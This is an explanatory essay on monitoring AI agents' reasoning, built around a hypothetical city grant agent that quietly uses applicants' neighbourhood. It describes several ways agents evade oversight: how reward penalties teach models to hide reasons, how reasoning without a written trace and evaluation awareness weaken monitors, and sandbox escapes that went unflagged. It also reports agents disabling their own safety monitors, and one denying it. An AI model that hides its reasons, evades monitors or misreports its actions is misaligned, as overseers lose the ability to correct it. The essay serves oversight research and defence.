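Probes also have to be trained to detect the relevant problem. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on data theft to activate when a grant agent thinks about Mill Road. If the city saved money by using such a probe to select what its monitor reads, the monitor might never receive the Mill Road refusal, even though it would have readily interpreted the remark.

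OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. In June, the staff on call could let the evaluation continue if they saw no need to stop it. Under the August rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This improves on the June arrangement, but it makes each false alarm more disruptive and gives tired responders a reason to dismiss alarms quickly.

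OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a city that spent $10,000 a month on running its agent would spend another $2,000 on monitoring it. The comparison is loose because the city would need different checks, and short grant cases are easier to read than long programming sessions.

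A monitoring system meant to cover everything can still go down. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, also quoted by thezvi, points out that monitoring runs on ordinary, unreliable infrastructure and asks whether people will accept systems that halt whenever the monitoring fails. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is off for almost nine hours a year. Halting is a nuisance for a programming agent in the middle of a job, but the grant office could hold its decision letters until the monitor is back and has read the backlog, so it has little excuse for sending out decisions unchecked.

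### Who gets to read the reasoning?

A developer can read its own models' full reasoning and activations, but its customers often can't. Duzan and Stickland, for example, had only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, and OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. For a joint study described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI gave the safety lab Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning for the length of the project, but limited how fast the lab could retrieve it.

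A more recent case suggests that full access is still a special arrangement. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought along with a version of the model that had fewer restrictions. An ordinary city office should not count on the same treatment. Before it buys an agent, it should find out whether the record will contain the full trace, a summary or neither, because the answer determines what it can monitor:

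| What the city receives | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the four criteria were met, whether both searches came first, and whether a sworn statement was acceptable |
| The agent's closing explanation as well | Whether the reason offered to the applicant is an approved one |
| A summary of the reasoning as well | Any other reasons that survived the summarising |
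| The full trace | Every reason the agent wrote down |

The first row covers six of the seven questions the city drew up from its rules, or 86%. The seventh, about other grounds, is the only one that could reveal the use of neighbourhood, so that percentage alone would make the city's position look much better than it is.

Summaries are risky for this purpose because whoever produces them doesn't know what the city cares about. The agent's remark that "stories like this from the Mill Road end rarely hold up" could become "the agent doubted the sworn statement and treated the documents as incomplete". That summary is fair, but it omits the only evidence of the departure. The ledgers tested by Nagarajan and colleagues had a similar weakness when a policy depended on exact wording. A city that receives only summaries can still investigate any bad reasons they include, but it should be even less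 reassured by a clean summary than by a clean trace.

The city could get around this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which would give it the full trace and the activations. It would need staff who can run the model safely, and it might have to accept a less capable agent. A cheaper option is to have the agent fill in a form listing each reason for its decision and the criterion it falls under. The form would be easy to check, but because the agent would be writing for the record, it might leave out some of its reasons. In Young's experiments, final answers mentioned a planted hint much less often than the reasoning traces did.

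The city also can't rely on the developer to monitor the agent. The developer can see more of the agent's reasoning than the city can, but its monitors check for theft, break-ins and sabotage, and they haven't been given the city's four criteria. Refusing a grant because of the applicant's street involves none of these offences. Unless the contract provides for it, nobody with access to the full reasoning is checking whether the agent's grounds were approved.

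Activations are even harder to monitor, because an organisation can examine them later only if it stored them or can still run the model. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after the July breach. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Written records can be read without the model that produced them, so the grant office can re-examine last spring's traces with a new question in mind even if it has since replaced the agent.

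Better storage would not have solved the investigators' whole problem. The July agents worked in complex environments and reasoned at length, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques struggle with such agents.

### Rules without a check

Some rules can also fall outside a monitor's coverage, as the ungraded conduct rules in *BABA-Bench* did. An organisation may read every run in full and still have no check for a third of its rules.

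The city can find such gaps by listing, for each rule, which record would prove that the agent broke it and whether the monitor receives that record. For the rule against recent grants, that record is the register of past grants. The register can lag behind other departments' payments, so the rule is only partly covered. If such delays affect one applicant in 500, the agent will appear to have followed the rule in all 10,000 daily decisions, even though the register will be out of date for about 20 of them. Most of those 20 applicants may have had no other payment, but the monitor cannot identify the ones who did.

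This exercise also has to be repeated when the rules change. If the city adds a fifth criterion in June and nobody writes a question for it until August, the monitor will report no violations of it before then.

### Reading what raised no alarm

To learn what a monitor misses, someone has to read a random sample of the decisions it didn't flag. A caseworker who reads only the suspicious-looking ones will learn little about the rest.

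Take the grant monitor from the previous section, which catches 9 of the day's 10 departures and leaves about 9,790 decisions unflagged. The city doesn't know that only one departure is among them. Caseworkers read a random 5%, about 490 decisions, and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the unflagged decisions were departures, the chance of a clean sample of n would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

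p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 490, p is 0.61%, which is about 60 of the 9,790 decisions. So the city can say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than about 60 departures that day. Since the monitor caught 9, it could have missed as many as 60 out of 69, or 87%.

A clean day is therefore very weak evidence, but clean days add up:

| Clean days in a row | Decisions read | Upper limit on unseen departures per day | Miss rate at that limit |
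|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 60 | 87% |
| 5 | 2,450 | 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 9,800 | 3 | 25% |
| 60 | 29,400 | 1 | 10% |

The city probably won't have 60 clean days. If the monitor misses one departure a day, the readers should find about three in that time, and those cases would be more useful than the clean days because they show what kind of reasoning gets past the monitor. Adding up days also assumes that the agent, the rules and the mix of applications stay the same. If the developer updates the model on day 40, the count should start again.

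Finding even one departure changes the estimate a lot. One among 490 decisions would suggest 20 a day among all the unflagged ones, with an upper limit of about 95. The city shouldn't be alarmed by the upper limit, but it should read more cases before deciding the departure was a fluke.

All these limits assume that a caseworker recognises every departure in the sample. If readers recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). In the earlier test with changed addresses, someone reading traces could have found at most one in seven of the affected decisions. With s = 1/7, there could be up to about 420 unseen departures a day even if readers found none in a sample of 490. The city should also rerun the sampled applications with a different address to detect influences that the agent doesn't write down.

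At ten minutes a case, reading 490 decisions takes about 82 hours, or a full day for ten caseworkers. A strong model could do the first reading, but the audit would then measure only the misses that model can recognise. If it assesses Mill Road the same way the monitor does, it will overlook the same misses, and the audit will make the monitor look better than it is.

The city's caseworkers can find more missed departures by reading mostly decisions that scored just below the alarm threshold. In the earlier table of thresholds, about 1,300 decisions a day score 2, just short of an alarm, and they contain on average 0.8 of the one departure missed each day. The other 0.2 is among the roughly 8,490 decisions that score 1. If caseworkers read 390 of the decisions that score 2 and 100 of those that score 1 each day, they should find a missed departure about every four days, compared with every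 20 days under simple random sampling.

To estimate the total, the city has to weight each departure it finds by the number of decisions it stands for. A departure among the 390 counts as 3.3, since caseworkers read 30% of that group, and one among the 100 counts as 85. Even if the sample of 100 contains no departures, there could be up to 255 among the decisions that score 1. The method is therefore good at finding near misses, but it is poor at ruling out a kind of departure that the monitor doesn't recognise. A city worried about reasons nobody has thought of should keep a good part of its sample purely random.

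### What someone outside can verify

Most of what the public knows about coverage comes from the developers themselves. An exception is a three-week exercise in July and August 2026, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of the company's agent activity the system covered. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They found weaknesses in the system.

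Measuring coverage requires access inside the company. An outsider can't work out the figure by testing the finished product, because the denominator is all the activity in the company, including training runs, evaluations and whatever someone has set up on a local machine. The exercise looked at the system as it stood on 21 July, before the changes OpenAI then had under way, so it did not assess the October version. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

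Developers also test their own monitors. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and attempts by testers to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but somebody has to have noticed them first. One early piece of evidence for the March system was that it had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but if employees report only blatant misconduct, a monitor could pass that test and miss everything subtle. Simulated attacks can be subtle, but they include only what somebody has imagined. Random audits can find misconduct that nobody expected if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

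The result of a simulated attack also depends on the stage of review at which the developer measures it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks got through the later filters to a person. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of planted departures, later filters forward 80% of those to reviewers, and reviewers act on 75% of what they see. The organisation then responds to only 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 57% of the departures.

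An outsider judging a monitoring system would need to know what share of activity it covers for each type of use, because a single average could hide an unmonitored evaluation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already treats monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployment as separate subjects, so this breakdown would be natural. The outsider would also need to know what share of planted cases reach a person, what share of those the person acts on, how closely the planted cases resemble real ones, and how long the process takes.

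A city could demand the same figures from a company that sells it a monitor, and check some of them itself. Each month it could plant 50 files in which the agent's trace gives an unapproved reason, and follow each one until a caseworker acts on it or the letter is ready to go out. If letters go out at five o'clock and alarms reach caseworkers the next morning, the monitor catches the departure too late for anyone to stop the applicant's letter.

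## Can agents evade these monitors, and is it getting easier?

Agents can sometimes evade their monitors, and in tests the newest models do so more often than earlier ones. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. UK AISI has since tracked the properties that make models monitorable, testing frontier models before release. On 2 December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

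The city therefore can't treat its monitor's miss rate as fixed. A monitor that catches nine out of ten departures this year may catch fewer once the developer replaces the model behind the agent, even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

An agent can also leave out a reason without trying to hide it, as in the loan decisions that depended on religion. An omission counts as evasion only if the agent, or the training that shaped it, has adapted to the monitor.

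### How a penalty can hide the conduct

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Suppose the grant agent's developer wants to stop it from relying on neighbourhood and adds the monitor's verdict to the reward:

reward = match − 0.5 × flag

Match is 1 if the decision agrees with past caseworkers' decisions, and flag is 1 if the monitor objects to the reasoning. Suppose also that past caseworkers gave neighbourhood a little weight, so an agent that uses it agrees with them 92% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that doesn't. For simplicity, assume the monitor flags 80% of the runs that give neighbourhood as a reason and no other runs.

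| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the neighbourhood and writes that it did | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Uses the neighbourhood and doesn't mention it | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decides on the four criteria alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, the first two rows earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the agent to change what it writes. With the penalty, runs that mention the neighbourhood lose almost half their reward and become rare. The agent could move to either of the other rows, but using the neighbourhood without mentioning it earns slightly more. Alarms then fall to almost nothing, and the developer may conclude that the bias has gone.

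An agent can evade these monitors without wanting to deceive anyone. In some runs, its reasoning happens to leave out the reason for its decision, and training makes those runs more common.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. They warned that this is hard to detect because the reasoning looks the same as that of a model that has stopped cheating.

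A later paper, *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, suggests that the damage depends on whether the reward for the reasoning text conflicts with the reward for the result. If the reasoning that earns a high score also helps the model get the task right, training should reinforce useful, readable reasoning. If the best result depends on reasoning that the text reward punishes, monitorability should suffer. The researchers trained models on two tasks, planting flaws in code and keeping track of coin flips, and this framework predicted how monitorability changed. Both tasks are much simpler than deciding who should get a grant, but the two rewards clearly conflict in the grant example above.

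### Pressure that nobody intended

Training can influence a model's reasoning even if the developer doesn't score it. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. Training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning, because the same network usually produces both. If people who rate answers can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings, which feed into training. A penalty for long reasoning could lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs.

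Training can favor cheating that a monitor misses even when the monitor's verdict is kept out of the reward. If a developer uses the monitor to find tasks on which the model cheats, repairs those tasks and trains again, the kinds of cheating that survive several rounds will be those the monitor didn't find.

OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

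Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Researchers had already noticed this in the early stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested several model families and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity, so developers can't count on getting it by default.

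### Solving problems without writing

Researchers track three abilities that make evasion easier for a model: solving hard problems without written reasoning, controlling what its reasoning says, and noticing that someone is watching.

To measure how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, evaluators stop it from writing any working and look for the hardest problems it still solves. UK AISI used mathematics problems and rated them by how long they would take a strong competition student. Before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, no model UK AISI had tested could solve problems rated above about 6 minutes. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Both times are estimates, and competition mathematics may be a poor guide to office work.

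Other researchers found a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found that, without a chain of thought, models such as GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. That time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

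The estimate for Astra is imprecise because the model solved nearly everything in the test, so the researchers had to assume it would score zero on much longer problems. They also cite a UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics rather than 40. Even the lowest figure in their range is well above the estimate for GPT-5.5.

This weakens one of the city's better safeguards. An agent adding up 200 bank transfers in three currencies used to have to write its running totals in the trace, where a monitor could check them. If a newer model can do much of that sum without writing it out, the totals may disappear from the trace, along with any sign that the agent left out a transfer or counted one twice.

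### Controlling the text

Researchers measure how well a model controls its reasoning by asking it to keep certain content out and checking whether it does. In earlier work, OpenAI found that reasoning models did this poorly. Larger models had more control, and all the models had less control as their reasoning got longer.

UK AISI found that recent models are better than their predecessors at leaving something out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but still struggle to keep it up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. An agent's reasoning about a grant might be only a few hundred words long, so that difficulty would give the city little protection. UK AISI doesn't report how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and the ability alone doesn't show that they ever would.

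### Noticing the monitor

An agent that can detect monitoring may behave well only while it is monitored. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching (also reported by ifeng).

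When a model thinks about being evaluated, its test results become harder to trust. This isn't misconduct, and researchers can at least see it if the model does it in writing. Suppose the city plants 50 made-up applications to measure its monitor's miss rate. If the agent recognises them and reasons more carefully than usual, the city will learn how well the monitor works on those 50 but not much about how well it works on the other 10,000 that day. Real past applications with one detail changed would be harder to recognise.

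### Getting past a monitor in a test

UK AISI also measured evasion directly by having models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which UK AISI identifies only by the codename Derwent, reached 32%, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

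The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused at the same rate in this sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of what customers should expect.

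A monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how hard the test is, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter traces can't be the whole explanation.

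OpenAI attributed the decline to greater capability. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, the company said that neither architecture changes nor direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible. The commentary suggests another possible cause in the training data, which may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring reasoning.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist and colleagues published a broader study of the causes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined four parts of a model's development and measured two of the three properties above, the ability to work without written reasoning and control over the text:

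| Part of development | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing. |
| Architecture, the design of the network | Some changes improve reasoning without writing. |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. |
| Training data written by other models | It can also increase this control. |

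The study measures prediction by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Developers try to lower this number because it generally makes a model more useful, so this cause of reduced monitorability is very hard to avoid.

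Architecture matters because it limits how much a network can work out before it writes a token. An ordinary network passes the text through its layers once per token. If it has 100 layers, it can do at most 100 steps in sequence, and anything longer has to go through the written text. A design that sends its results through the same layers four times allows 400. Media reports say that Astra uses such a "looped" design, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this, according to *Transparency Disclosures*. The November study found that some architectural changes have this effect, but it leaves open how much they contributed in Astra, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's account of that model.

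Pachocki and colleagues call the two properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that is able to leave out its reasons may still write them down. They nevertheless conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, a developer's models would become less monitorable even if it never penalised a flagged trace.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

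The clearest recent cases outside a test come from OpenAI's own coding work. On 3 October 2026, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts. Three days later, one running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor and then told the programmer it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

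OpenAI has not decided whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or have some tendency to evade monitoring. The first agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have taken these to cover the alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial, which fits a tendency to evade monitoring better than it fits excessive zeal, although agents sometimes give wrong accounts of their own work for no apparent reason.

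Reading agents' reasoning hasn't settled whether excessive zeal explains their attempts to evade monitoring. According to UK AISI's summary of developers' reports, the reasoning stayed transparent when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their runs or weaken monitoring, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself. A better test might give agents similar instructions in settings where following them too literally would disable an ordinary feature instead of a monitor. If agents disabled monitors much more often than ordinary features, excessive zeal would be a poor explanation.

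The city can protect itself without knowing the motive. The agent should not have permission to change the monitor or its settings. The office can also check that every decision has a verdict. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions and the monitor returns 9,400 verdicts, the office should hold the other 600 letters until someone finds out why they have no verdict.

### Misconduct that needs long reasoning

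UK AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In the sandbox test, for example, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. However, UK AISI sees no sign that the overall decline will reverse by itself.

Experiments with planted hints give similar results. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication of the work by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required real computation, they had to write it out in their reasoning, where a monitor could find it.

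The reward example shows why this helps even against training pressure. Suppose the agent could use the neighbourhood well only by writing about it, and its decisions matched the caseworkers' just 70% of the time when it used the neighbourhood without mentioning it. Doing so would then earn 0.70, while deciding on the four criteria would earn 0.90, so the same penalty would remove the bias instead of hiding it as before.

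A developer can keep more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that such a model can be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, but it uses more computing power. Their study predates Astra, so the trade-off may be less favourable now. In May, Taylor gave a personal view that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, but warned that oversight may become harder.

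The city benefits less from all this, because a biased refusal takes hardly any reasoning.

### Keeping alarms out of training

The most direct response to training pressure is never to use a monitor's verdict on reasoning as a reward. OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. This rule requires no extra computing power, but a developer who finds bad reasoning can't simply train the model to stop. The developer has to find what in the tasks or data caused the behavior, which is slower and may fail.

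A rule against supervising a model's reasoning may also prevent training that would make models safer. Korbak and colleagues think such supervision could plausibly improve a model's behaviour and help with tasks whose results are hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also accepts that future research may support it even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. The rule still seems sensible on present evidence, because a developer that breaks it may lose its best way to find out whether the training worked.

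The city can create the same pressure without training anything. Suppose an official rewrites the agent's instructions every month and keeps whichever version raises the fewest alarms. After a year, the city may have selected the instructions under which the agent mentions neighbourhoods least. Duzan and Stickland showed how this could happen when they told agents to ignore irrelevant details, which made the remaining influence of those details harder to detect. The city should judge new instructions by rerunning old files with different addresses, not by counting alarms.

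### Combining signals

An agent's actions or activations may still reveal what it leaves out of its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring reasoning as one layer among several, as OpenAI already does. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) found that reading the reasoning worked better than checking actions alone in practical settings, although those results also predate Astra.

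Each extra signal adds computing costs and false alarms, and many customers can't read activations. When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that monitoring of reasoning had "no good substitute now".

The city's address test is a cheaper signal. It compares decisions, so it works the same way whether the agent writes a full trace, a misleading one or none. But it can't show why the agent treated two applicants differently.

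### Publishing the measurements

If monitorability declines a little with each model, customers and regulators may not notice until a monitor fails. *Transparency Disclosures* proposes that developers regularly report five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the model's raw reasoning and check the relevant details of its architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
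- how well the reasoning matches what produced the answer
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company had reported all five, but at least one had reported each, so publishing the full set is feasible. Redwood Research also wants companies to track how much their models can do without written reasoning, because this can reveal a decline in monitorability before any monitor starts missing things.

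The reports would be a fairly small burden on developers. Giving access to raw reasoning would be a bigger one, because rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The proposal limits this access to qualified outsiders, so an ordinary city would have to rely on what those outsiders publish. The proposal also lets developers choose their own tests. This leaves room for better methods and makes the tests harder to game than a fixed one, but two developers' scores may not be comparable.

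Some disclosure may now be mandatory in Europe. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice makes such disclosure a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a bad result. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew much criticism, and released the model anyway. Korbak and colleagues want developers to use monitorability scores when deciding what to train and release, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning is harder to monitor. That could mean giving up some capability, which is difficult for a company whose competitors don't do the same.

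Before the city accepts a new model for its grant agent, it can run the same planted departures and changed addresses through the old and new versions. If the monitor misses noticeably more with the new version, the city, which has no competitors to worry about, can keep the old one for as long as the developer offers it.
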